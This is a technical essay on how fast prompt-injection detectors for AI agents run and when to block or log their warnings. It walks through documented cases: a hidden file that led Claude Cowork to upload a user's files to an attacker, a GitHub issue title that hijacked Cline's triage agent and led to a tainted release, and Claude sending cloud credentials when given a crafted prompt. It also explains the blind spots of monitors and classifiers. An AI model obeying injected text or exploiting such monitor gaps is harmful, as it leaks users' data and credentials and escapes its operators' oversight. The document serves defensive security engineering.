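A checking model's speed can depend more on how much text it writes than on how large the model is. LlamaGuard-3-8B has twice as many parameters as Safety Sentry and ran on the same kind of GPU, yet it was ten times faster. It wrote an average of three tokens, enough for only a verdict, while Safety Sentry wrote 78, which included its decision, a reason and sometimes a question for the user.

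*HARISSA* (2026), a study of language models on local hardware, provides a way to check this explanation. It divides a model's response time into the time to process the prompt and the time to generate each token. On one A40 GPU, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 took 82.5 ms for the prompt and 17.14 ms for each token. Safety Sentry started from a model of that family and size, so 78 tokens should take it

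82.5 + 78 × 17.14 ≈ 1,419 ms

The estimate is within 10% of the measured 1.57 seconds. Agent histories may be longer than the medical questions used in *HARISSA*, which could explain the difference. By this estimate, generating output takes 94% of the time. A three-token output would take the same model about 0.13 seconds.

The user may not have to wait for all 78 tokens. Safety Sentry writes some reasoning, then its decision, then the explanation. A runtime that reads the output as it arrives could execute an approved action as soon as the decision appears. Putting the decision before the reasoning would save more time, but the model would then decide without reasoning first.

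OpenAI also reports that its own check runs faster when the checking model writes less. By default, the model returns only a flag and a confidence score, but a developer can also ask it to describe what the agent is doing and quote evidence. Leaving out the description and evidence reduced the median delay by 40% on average, with a range of 18 to 67% across models, and OpenAI says that detection performance stayed the same. It recommends turning them on only for development and debugging. An operator who wants an explanation for the log could request it in a separate call after the verdict, so that the agent doesn't wait for it.

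A smaller model in the same product line isn't always faster. In OpenAI's measurements, gpt-5-mini had a median latency of 5.9 seconds, against 4.0 seconds for the larger gpt-5. Both models reason before they answer, so a likely cause is that gpt-5-mini reasoned for longer. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was faster than gpt-4.1 at the median (1,481 ms against 1,742 ms) but slower at the 95th percentile (2,563 ms against 2,296 ms), so the choice between them depends on whether an operator cares more about typical or slow cases. OpenAI released all four models in 2025, so an operator who uses a newer one needs new measurements.

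Longer text also takes longer to check, especially for classifiers that scan it piece by piece. DeFuse took 0.43 ms for an email of 20 words, 2.89 ms for one of 500 and less than 10 ms for one of 2,000. BrowseSafe-Guard reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, so the page's format affects how much it has to scan. The same test pages took 213 ms each as HTML, 144 ms as an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that screen readers use) and 81 ms as Markdown, a plain format with little markup. Over 20 pages, HTML would add 4.3 seconds and Markdown 1.6. The operator can't choose a format by speed alone, because the detector has to examine the version that the agent will read, and its errors differ between formats.

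Attackers can affect this part of the delay because they write some of the text. *MINE* (2026) measured several defences on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running on four H100 GPUs. Under an attack that greatly lengthened the input, a defence that had an extra language model read all of it took two to three times as long, including the main model's reply. An operator can set a maximum length for each check, but then has to decide what to do with the text beyond it.

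A check that reads the conversation as well as the latest output has more to process as the run continues. OpenAI's check includes up to ten turns by default, and a developer can reduce this to one. The limit keeps the prompt from growing throughout a long run, though one turn may still contain a long document.

If the detector runs on another company's servers, each check also includes a trip across the network and possibly time in a queue. OpenAI doesn't separate these delays from the model's own time. They matter more when the detector is fast. A 50 ms round trip would make a 3 ms check take about 18 times as long, but would add only 3% to a 1,481 ms check. Running DeFuse on the same machine as the agent therefore preserves nearly all of its speed advantage, while moving a slow judge closer would barely help. If the detector has to be remote, the runtime can send several short messages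 in one request and make only one trip.

Load can add more delay than distance. *HARISSA*'s measurements come from a GPU that handled one request at a time. If a company's employees all start their agents at nine in the morning, delays on the same hardware may be much longer because the checks have to queue.

Running the agent again is slow because each rerun includes at least one call to the agent's own model, which is usually much larger than a detector. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AgentSentry increased the average number of model calls from 4.49 to 8.04, the number of tokens from 4,654 to 11,698, and the average time by a factor of 2.22. AgentSentry can compare up to four versions of a step, but it reuses results where it can, so the number of calls didn't rise fourfold. Removing the suspect text needs no extra model call, and the reruns cause most of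 the delay.

On attacked tasks, AgentSentry increased the time from 26.37 to 50.10 seconds, a factor of 1.90. The ratio is lower than on harmless tasks because stopping an injection also cuts out the steps the agent would have taken to obey it. In the same test, four other defences that analyse an agent's behaviour as it runs took between 53 and 84 seconds. *AttriGuard* describes another system that reruns the agent. The total time with that system was 32 to 41 seconds, about three times as long as with no defence. Some systems that isolate untrusted content from the agent's planning took ten to a hundred times as long as the undefended agent.

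### What a second costs in different uses

Figures for how long a check takes are easier to find than figures for how much the wait bothers users. Ahmed and colleagues budget 100 ms for all the checks on a chatbot's reply, compared with 300 to 2,000 ms for the model itself. Chen, Hu and Wang consider 1.57 seconds per step well within the budget of an interactive agent. The two budgets differ by a factor of more than fifteen, and both are engineering judgments that were not tested on people waiting for answers. The difference also reflects what each team was building. Users would notice an extra 1.57 seconds from a chatbot that replies in one second, but users of an agent that takes 3.75 seconds per step are already used to waiting.

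The delay from a blocking check matters most in a voice assistant, because the user hears it as silence and may start speaking again, which can interrupt the reply. The assistant can say that it is looking something up, but this works less well if it is repeated after every tool call. Users are unlikely to notice a classifier that takes a few milliseconds. If the assistant already needs 1.5 seconds to look something up and answer, a judge that takes another 1.5 seconds would roughly double the silence.

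In a text chat, the user may be able to start reading a reply while the model writes the rest. But a check on a tool output must finish before the model can begin an answer that depends on that output, so the whole delay falls before the first word. With Ahmed and colleagues' range for model time, one call to OpenAI's check would lengthen a reply from between 0.3 and 2 seconds to between 1.8 and 3.5 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues' own filter fits the 100 ms budget because a chatbot usually retrieves documents once per question. An agent that ran the whole filter on 20 tool outputs would need about twelve times that budget.

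For coding agents, the number of tool outputs matters more than the time per check, since a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. An agent that handles 200 outputs at 3.75 seconds per step takes 12.5 minutes. The whole layered filter would add 12 seconds, which few people would notice, while OpenAI's check would add almost five minutes. A developer who watches the agent and corrects it would lose all of that time, but one who has moved on to another task may lose none. Many of these outputs, such as the contents of files the developer wrote, carry less risk than a web page, so an operator could save time by checking only text that outsiders can change. That requires reliable records of where each text came from, because an attacker's text can enter a project through a downloaded library or a bug report.

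For overnight work, nobody is waiting for each answer, so an extra 30 seconds per run makes no practical difference if the results are ready by morning. But an agent that processes 10,000 documents one at a time would spend about 4.1 hours waiting for a check that takes 1,481 ms per document, which could push the job past its deadline. Fifty agents working at the same time would reduce that to about five minutes, if the detector could keep up with them. The operator would then be buying detector capacity to meet the deadline, so the cost of blocking would be easier to estimate in money than when a user is waiting ("When to block and when to log" includes this cost in the decision).

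## What an injection can do before anyone reads the log

Logging warnings spares users the wait for the detector, but a warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it before the harmful tool call runs. For a parallel check, the exposure window was the detector's time plus the time to cancel the run. Logging usually adds a person to the process, so the window has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + alert time + response time

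Detection time ends when the detector records its verdict. Alert time runs from then until someone who can act sees the warning. Response time runs from then until the action takes effect, not just until someone starts responding. For example, it ends when the agent has stopped or the stolen password no longer works. As with a parallel check, logging prevents a side effect only if these three times total less than H, the time the agent takes to reach the harmful call.

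### Fifteen minutes in agent steps

Suppose someone tries to stop the agent 15 minutes after the model reads the injection. At 3.75 seconds per step, GPT-5.5's pace in Chen, Hu and Wang's test, the agent can complete 900 ÷ 3.75 = 240 steps in that time. Many runs would be over by then. The office assistant would have sent the contract after seven seconds and finished its summary three seconds later. Even the coding agent with 200 tool outputs would have finished after 12.5 minutes.

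Replacing a 1.5-second detector with a 3 ms one shortens a 15-minute window by only 1.5 seconds, which is less than 0.2% of the window and less than half the time the agent takes for one step. Nearly all of the window is alert time and response time, and the alert alone can take far longer than 15 minutes. If the detector logs a warning at 5 p.m. and the security team reads it at 9 a.m. the next day, the agent has had time for 15,360 steps.

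A program could watch the log and stop the agent without waiting for a person. This removes most of the delay, but the program is then a check running in parallel with the agent, and its false alarms will stop some harmless users' runs.

An operator also cannot rely on the agent's user to report an attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan to test whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT fetched a victim's email data and sent it to the attacker within a single turn, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since blocked that route.

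### Anthropic's argument for live inspection

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, argues that operators should inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though this adds latency. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that follows an injection uses permissions it really has.
2. Its calls therefore succeed, and they look like any other authorised call.
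3. The log therefore contains only successful, authorised calls. In Anthropic's words, "There's no after-the-fact signal to find."
4. Live inspection is therefore worth its delay, although it will miss some attacks.

Researchers at Microsoft describe a hypothetical finance agent that reads an invoice mailbox, searches company documents and sends confirmations. An outsider's email could direct it to search for sensitive information and send the results to the attacker. The agent would need no new permissions, because searching and sending mail are both part of its job. Microsoft concludes that such behaviour is difficult to detect with traditional controls. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells a product that checks tool calls before they execute. Some injected agents will also attempt calls they have no permission for, and those failed calls show up in a log.

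Whether the third premise follows from the second depends on what the log records. Datadog, a monitoring company, examined its internal agents. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report, in agreement with Anthropic, that application logs may record an agent's final call without the prompt, retrieved document or tool result that led to it. But Datadog responded by recording whole sessions, which link the final call to the text that came before it.

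In the email example, a log of actions would show a successful message with a contract attached. A session record would also contain the stranger's email, and if a detector had checked that email and logged its verdict, the record would include a warning beside the planted line. Anthropic's third step therefore holds for logs that record only actions, but not for asynchronous logging as defined here, because the logged verdict on the tool output is the kind of signal Anthropic expects to be missing.

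A detector with 90% recall misses one attack in ten, and an investigator would then need some other reason to open the session. If the full text is stored, the operator can scan it again with a better detector. Even a flagged session may leave doubt about what happened. One of Datadog's detection rules looks for sessions that contain both a suspected attempt to extract data and sensitive tool output. Levine and colleagues point out that a match gives responders a possible path to investigate but doesn't prove that any data left the system.

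Anthropic's conclusion is easier to defend with an argument about timing. A log could contain the stranger's email, the attacker's address and the stolen contract, but the contract would already be outside the company by the time anyone read the log. This argument applies even if the attack is visible, as long as the harm is quick and hard to undo, which is true of a leaked contract but not of every harm.

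Live inspection can also come too late. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack that used a malicious skill, a file of instructions that extends what Claude Code can do. The skill sent a credential to the attacker while the software was still preparing the file's text for the model. The model then refused to follow the skill, but the attacker already had the credential. A detector placed just before the model call would also have run too late.

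### Files that left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

A demonstration against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows how ordinary a harmful call can look. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the user's own, which can contact only a list of approved internet domains. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 14 January 2026) describes the attack as a creative way around that list.

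The security company PromptArmor found a way to steal files through Claude Cowork and published the steps in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, adds a file found online, and asks for an analysis. The added file contains hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Without needing anyone's approval at any step, Cowork follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate to that account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

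The upload went to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. The proxy, which filtered outgoing traffic by destination, let the request through. Anthropic writes that its servers couldn't have distinguished the upload from legitimate traffic either, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's software.

A record of destinations would therefore have shown nothing unusual, but the request used the attacker's key instead of the user's. To block such requests, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that machine's own session token.

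Anthropic also writes that the model and its classifiers couldn't have helped, because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. That is plausible for the upload but less so for the file, which contained hidden instructions and a stranger's access key. Detectors on tool outputs are built to find that sort of text. Neither company reports whether such a detector would have flagged the file.

PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model, but the attack also worked on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which uploaded customer records in the same way in a separate test. Anthropic had known of the underlying flaw since an earlier report about its chat product. PromptArmor reports no theft from a real user. If one had occurred, a warning in the log could have led Anthropic to close the attacker's account, but Anthropic could not have erased what the attacker had already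 read or copied.

### Twenty days between injection and release

An incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, had real consequences and left a more detailed timeline. In December 2025, Cline set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's side from public GitHub records.

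- 1 January 2026: the researcher Adnan Khan reports the weakness to Cline privately. He receives no answer.
- 28 January: an unknown attacker files a bug report with an injection in its title, and closes it about five minutes later.
- 9 February: Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its publishing credentials. It deletes the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install its command-line tool.
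- 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time: someone uses the remaining token to publish an altered version of the tool.
- 17 February, by 11:23 a.m.: Cline has published a clean version and revoked the token.

The altered version installed one extra program, a legitimate agent called OpenClaw, and did no other damage. Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of affected machines may differ, since a download doesn't always lead to an installation.

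Rizwan puts the exposure window at about eight hours, counting from the altered release. The window was 20 days if it began with the injection, assuming that the attacker of 28 January obtained the token. Bargury concludes with high confidence that this attacker did, but Cline's account doesn't identify who stole the token or when.

Logging could have been enough in the Cline case. The injection may have taken only minutes, but nothing harmful reached developers for almost three weeks. If a detector had flagged the bug report's title and someone had read the warning within a day or two, Cline could have removed the agent and revoked the token well before the release.

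A fast response can still be ineffective. Cline began responding within half an hour of Khan's publication, but the token kept working for another eight days. Staff had checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed one. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working. Even on the day of the release, most of the delay may have come after detection. HackerNoobTips, a minor security blog, credits StepSecurity with spotting the altered version in 14 minutes. If that is right, detection took about 3% of the eight hours.

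### What a late response can still do

How much an operator loses by responding late depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | What a late response can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| An edited file or record | Restore an earlier version, if one exists | Decisions that people based on the false version |
| An exposed password or token | Revoke it | Anything the attacker did or copied while it worked |
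| A payment | Ask the bank to stop or return it | The loss, if the recipient has already moved the money |
| Disclosed data | Warn the people affected and limit further access | The attacker's knowledge of it |
| Text saved to the agent's memory | Delete it | Whatever the agent did in sessions that read it |

An operator can make some harms reversible in advance. A deleted file is recoverable only if a copy exists, so Cowork lets users share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. A false edit can still cause trouble before anyone restores the original. If the office assistant changes the bank details on an invoice, restoring the file helps only if it happens before someone pays the invoice.

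Responding faster has the clearest benefit when an attacker has obtained credentials, because the attacker can keep using a token until someone revokes it. Revoking a token is easier when it belongs only to the agent. Cowork's virtual machine receives its own token for each session, with limited permissions, and an administrator can revoke it without affecting the user's. If an agent uses a developer's credentials instead, revoking them also locks the developer out. Levine and colleagues add that when credentials are shared this way, the receiving service may be unable to tell whether the developer or the agent made a request, so the investigation also takes longer.

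Whether someone can stop a payment depends on how quickly the bank processes it. If the bank hasn't processed the transfer, someone who responds 15 minutes later may still be able to stop it. If the money arrives within seconds, they can only try to recover it.

Disclosure is the least reversible of these harms. A company can change a leaked password, but a competitor who has read a contract will still know its terms. The files in PromptArmor's demonstration included parts of people's social security numbers, which their owners can't easily replace. When data like this leaks, a logged warning helps the company notify people and prevent a repeat, but it can't undo the disclosure.

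An injection saved to memory can cause further harm after the run has ended. Many agents keep notes, preferences or project instructions that the runtime loads at the start of each session. Anthropic warns that an injection in any of these returns whenever the agent starts, and that a growing share of an agent's context persists this way. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that poisoned memory was one of four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

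Suppose the stranger's email leads the assistant to save a note that the user wants every contract copied to an outside address. Stopping the run after 15 minutes leaves the note in place. If the assistant starts 20 times a day and someone finds the note after five days, 100 sessions have read it. The responder has to delete the note, look for copies of it, and check all 100 sessions for contracts that the assistant sent out.

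Such a delay can also help the operator. If the note does nothing until the next morning's session, a person who reads the log that evening can delete it in time. A detector can also check the note again each time the runtime loads the memory, and Anthropic expects checks at the start of a session to become more common. These later checks may be less likely to catch the injection than the first. The agent may have rewritten the instruction in its own words as a note about the user's preferences, which looks less suspicious than a command in a stranger's email.

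### Logs that carry the injection

A record of an injection can contain the injected text. Agents that read the records, for instance to summarise the day's warnings or investigate an incident, can be exposed to it.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Staff then shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone noticed that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and could now encounter it. Staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, so they could detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

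The canary shows that an agent has read the prompt but doesn't stop the agent from following it. It is a form of logging, so the harm may happen before anyone sees the warning.

An ordinary detector log carries a similar risk if each warning quotes the suspicious passage. The quotation helps a human reviewer judge the warning, but an agent that summarises the log also reads the quoted text. The operator can give that agent only the verdict, the time and a reference to the message, and keep the full text where people can open it. Blocking doesn't remove this risk, because operators usually want a record of what they blocked.

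The risk also depends on what the second agent can do. Datadog uses language models to grade stored conversations between other agents and their users. Levine and colleagues note that a conversation might include instructions for the grader to ignore its criteria and approve an unsafe response. This could distort the score, but the grader has no tools and can't act on anyone's behalf. An investigating agent that can query customer records and send messages could act on injected instructions, so its operator should check the logs it reads as carefully as any other tool output.

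### How often current models follow injections

The harm described so far occurs only if the model obeys the planted text, and the best models now rarely do. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of about 0.1% on a single attempt. When attackers had 100 attempts and adapted to earlier failures, the success rate rose to 5 to 6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5, two versions earlier, failed far more often in a Gray Swan test.

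Anthropic replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models did so well on it. The successor, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards, contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces (TechFeed). Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's published account of the model's testing. The most recent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan says it funds independently, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

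| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Successor benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Successor benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
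| Muse Spark (Meta) | Successor benchmark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Successor benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan tracker | Not given | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan tracker | Not given | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

The tests use different attacks, so Opus 4.8's 0.5% doesn't mean it was weaker than Opus 4.7. Comparisons within one test are safer, and they show large differences between models. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Nemotron, an open-weight model, about 40 times as often as Gemini 4 Argon.

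Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. The smaller Haiku 5.5 was less resistant to injections than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). An operator who chooses a small model for speed may therefore have to rely more on the detector.

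Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send many emails. If attempts on Opus 5 were independent, a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would give a 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 (1 − 0.998¹⁵), but the reported figure is 2.0%. One likely explanation is that successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. If so, an attacker who finds one of them would succeed more often than the average rate.

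How the agent works with its tools can also change the rate. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Browser agents have since improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Still, if those scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

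Attackers also don't have to use the benchmark's attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models do so well on the commonly used robustness tests that those tests can no longer measure improvement, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for further weaknesses.

For an operator, a low rate reduces how often an attack succeeds. If the company's mailboxes receive 50 planted messages and the model follows 4.7% of them, the company should expect between two and three successful attacks. At 0.1%, it should expect 0.05, or one for every 1,000 planted messages. The harm from that one is the same as before, because the contract is just as public if the model resisted the other 999. ("When to block and when to log" combines the two quantities into an expected loss.)

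A low rate of successful injections can also make people slower to respond to the log. The detector in the earlier example flagged 45 planted messages and 100 harmless ones. If the model follows 0.1% of injections, only about one in 3,200 of those warnings would come from a successful attack. A reviewer who has opened hundreds of warnings without finding any damage has little reason to hurry with the next, so the alert time may grow as successful attacks become rarer.

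Operators may also give models more to do as they become safer. Anthropic observes that training has steadily made failures less likely, while the damage one failure could cause grows as agents gain capabilities and access. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but a company then lets its assistant read ten times as many confidential files, each successful attack could leak ten times as much data, leaving the expected total unchanged.

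## Letting the model read while holding back its actions

When the office assistant's model reads the stranger's email, only the model's context changes. The harm comes when the runtime sends the contract. An operator can therefore let the model read each tool output immediately, run the detector in parallel, and hold back the next side effect until the detector finishes. A flag still comes in time to prevent the harm, and on many steps the user doesn't wait for the detector.

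In the example, the file search only reads, so the runtime can run it immediately. Under the parallel check, an eight-second detector was too late because the runtime had sent the email after seven seconds. Here the runtime holds the email for one more second and cancels it when the detector flags the injection. OpenAI's Agents SDK also starts the check and the agent together by default, but its runtime doesn't hold tool calls until the check finishes.

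### How long a step takes

Let M be the time the model takes to reply after a tool output arrives, D the time the detector takes to check that output, and T the time taken by the tool the model calls next. Under pre-call blocking, the step takes D + M + T. If the detector and the model start together and the tool waits for both, the step takes

max(M, D) + T

where max(M, D) is the longer of the two times. The check adds D − M seconds if it is slower than the model, and nothing if it is faster.

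Suppose the check takes 1.5 seconds, the tool takes one, and the model replies in 3.75, which was GPT-5.5's pace per step in Chen, Hu and Wang's test. If the check runs while the model is replying, the step takes 4.75 seconds, the same as with no check. Over 20 such steps, this saves the 30 seconds that blocking would have added. With a model that replies in one second, the check would finish after the reply, and the user would wait an extra half second on every step.

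| Model call | Check | No check | Overlapped check | Pre-call blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 s | 1.5 s | 4.75 s | 4.75 s | 6.25 s |
| 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 3.75 s | 5.9 s | 4.75 s | 6.9 s | 10.65 s |

The last row uses the median time of OpenAI's check with gpt-5-mini. Even a detector that slow adds about two seconds to each step instead of six.

Running the check during the model call also hides most of the differences in how long checks take. If the model call takes 3.75 seconds, even a check at the 95th percentile of OpenAI's timings for gpt-4.1-mini, about 2.56 seconds, adds no delay.

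When the detector flags something, the runtime can cancel the model call and start a new one without the suspect text. That step then takes D + M + T, the same as under blocking. A false positive rate of 1% per output therefore adds an average of 0.015 seconds to a step with a 1.5-second check. The operator also pays for the discarded part of the reply.

A check on a proposed action, unlike one on tool output, can't overlap with the model call because it has to wait for the model to propose the action. It therefore adds latency, but only on steps with a side effect, and the delay can be very short. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a gate that applies fixed rules about an action's scope, intent, impact and clearance in compiled code, and reports that the gate adds less than a millisecond per call. Checking the action also avoids some false alarms. *StepGuard* (2026) points out that a context may contain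 a risk source and still be safe if the agent handles it correctly. A detector that reads only the stranger's email would flag it even if the model ignored the injected instructions.

The operator has to decide separately whether to hold back the final answer. If the operator wants to protect against a false summary, the answer must also wait for the last verdict. A 1.5-second check adds no delay if the user receives the whole summary after three seconds. If the application streams the text and the first word would have appeared after half a second, the check delays it by one second.

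### What the runtime has to get right

The runtime has to know which calls have side effects, and tool names are a poor guide. A shell command can do almost anything. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the agent can put a line from a contract it has read into the URL it requests, and the attacker's server then records it.

*SPECMEM* (2026) tests a gate that relies on labels. Its system drafts tool calls ahead of time and may execute them before checking that the draft was right, which is dangerous if a wrong draft sends or deletes something. In simulated streams of 400 calls, a gate that held back every tool labelled as having irreversible effects ran no wrong irreversible calls. It still ran about 214 safe calls early, and it delayed about 41 calls that turned out to be correct. A gate based on confidence in the draft ran more calls early, but some of them were harmful. *SPECMEM*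 acknowledges that the label-based gate caused no such harm because it was designed never to run unsafe tools early. That protection depends on every label being correct, and the simulation covered only wrong guesses, without an attacker looking for a mislabelled tool.

Writes to memory must count as side effects, even though nothing leaves the company, because the assistant will read a saved instruction again in later sessions. Messages to other agents must count too. If the assistant passes the stranger's request to a second agent before the verdict arrives, cancelling the assistant's step won't stop the second agent from working on it.

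The runtime must also discard the flagged step. By the time the verdict arrives, the model may have written a plan to find the contract and forward it. Removing only the stranger's email would leave that plan in the prompt, and the model would read it again on the next call, in its own words and under its own role. The runtime therefore has to remove the suspect text and everything after it, including the results of any file search.

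Some published designs do part of this. In *SafeHarness* (2026), if a judge finds a tool call unsafe after a closer causal analysis, it blocks the call and the system rolls back to the last checkpoint. *Think Before You Act* (2026) checks only hand-offs of the task and tool calls that write something. When a proposed action fails the check, the runtime discards it and asks the model for another, with feedback that stays in the prompt only temporarily. A fixed limit on the number of revisions prevents an endless loop if the model keeps proposing the same email.

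### Two measurements of overlapped checks

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, timed a check that runs alongside the model. They studied conflicts between instructions of different authority, such as a system message that requires English and a later request for French. In one test, the model's compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% to zero as the conversation between the two instructions grew from one exchange to eight. The same model was almost always right when asked directly whether the two instructions conflicted.

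Their parallel input monitor (PIM) uses this. A second thread of the same model reads the conversation and answers only the question about conflict, while the main thread writes its reply. If the monitor finds a conflict, the system discards the reply, adds a warning after the offending message and restarts the main thread. They compared it with a sequential output monitor, in which the model finishes a draft, reviews it and rewrites it if necessary.

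The second measurement comes from *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checks a model's reply for harmful content sentence by sentence. The user sees each sentence only after it passes, and the model writes the next one during the check.

| Measurement | No check | Overlapped | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Suh, median reply | 46.8 s | 54.8 s | 69.4 s |
| Kariyappa and Suh, 95th percentile | 116.5 s | 125.9 s | 154.5 s |
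| SentGuard, delay added at 20 to 160 tokens per second | – | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| SentGuard, delay added at 320 tokens per second | – | 102.5 ms | 576 ms |

SentGuard's figures follow almost directly from the formula. An average reply has 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and each check takes 36 ms, so pausing for every check adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. At 160 tokens per second, the model generates a piece in 62.5 ms, so every check except the last finishes while the next piece is being generated. At 320 tokens per second, a piece takes only 31.25 ms, so the checks fall behind by 4.75 ms per piece. Fifteen of these delays plus the final check add up to about 107 ms, close to the reported figure.

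PIM fits the formula less well. The formula predicts no delay when the monitor finishes first, yet the median rose by eight seconds, or 17%. Some monitor calls may have taken longer than the replies. The two threads also shared a server with eight H100 GPUs, which was handling 96 examples at a time, so they probably slowed each other down. Kariyappa and Suh don't separate these causes. An operator who runs the monitor on separate hardware would avoid the slowdown from sharing.

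Neither timing transfers directly to tool outputs. Kariyappa and Suh measured theirs on 96 chat conversations without tools or conflicts, using Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model. The replies took more than ten times as long as a typical agent step, which gave the monitor plenty of time to finish. Their sequential monitor also reviews the draft, while PIM reads the input, so the 69.4 seconds don't show how much delay PIM would add if the model waited for it. Yu, Wang and colleagues estimated their delays by replaying finished replies at set speeds, not by measuring a live server under load. A tool output also usually arrives complete, so a detector can't check one piece while the next is arriving. The closest equivalent is a slow command that prints its results line by line, which a detector could check as they appear.

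The protection carries over better. Kariyappa and Suh also ran PIM on AgentDojo, where injections do arrive in tool outputs. With the monitor, attack success against Gemma fell from 3.69% to zero, and the share of user tasks completed stayed at about 90%. Attack success against GPT-5.3 fell from 0.53% to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no successful attacks with or without the monitor. Kariyappa and Suh report no latency for these runs. False alarms may matter more in a long agent run than in a chat. On harmless rule-following conversations, Gemma's monitor gave an unnecessary warning in 0.2% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so in 12.2%, a rate at which the runtime would discard roughly one harmless reply in eight.

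### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is the best-documented product that gates actions separately from reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two checks, one on what the model reads and one on what it does.

The first is a probe on Anthropic's servers that scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from outside tools before they enter the model's context. If a text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning that the model should treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request.

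The second check is a classifier, at launch a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, that judges an action before the runtime executes it. Whether an action reaches the classifier depends on what it could damage:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without it.
- File edits inside the user's project also run without it, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
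- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

Users can write rules that exempt particular commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would also exempt the most dangerous commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool outputs and none of the agent's own prose. An injection in a file therefore can't influence it, and neither can the agent's justifications for its actions. In Anthropic's example, a file contains a request to post the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive that request, but it can still block the call because nothing the user asked for involves sending secrets to an outside address.

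Because the classifier doesn't see command output, it can't determine whether the number of a job the agent cancels, if the user never mentioned it, came from a query or was made up. The current documentation describes a similar case, in which a command deletes whatever folder a variable names and the name came only from earlier command output. The classifier can't determine what the command would delete, so Anthropic blocks such deletions until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

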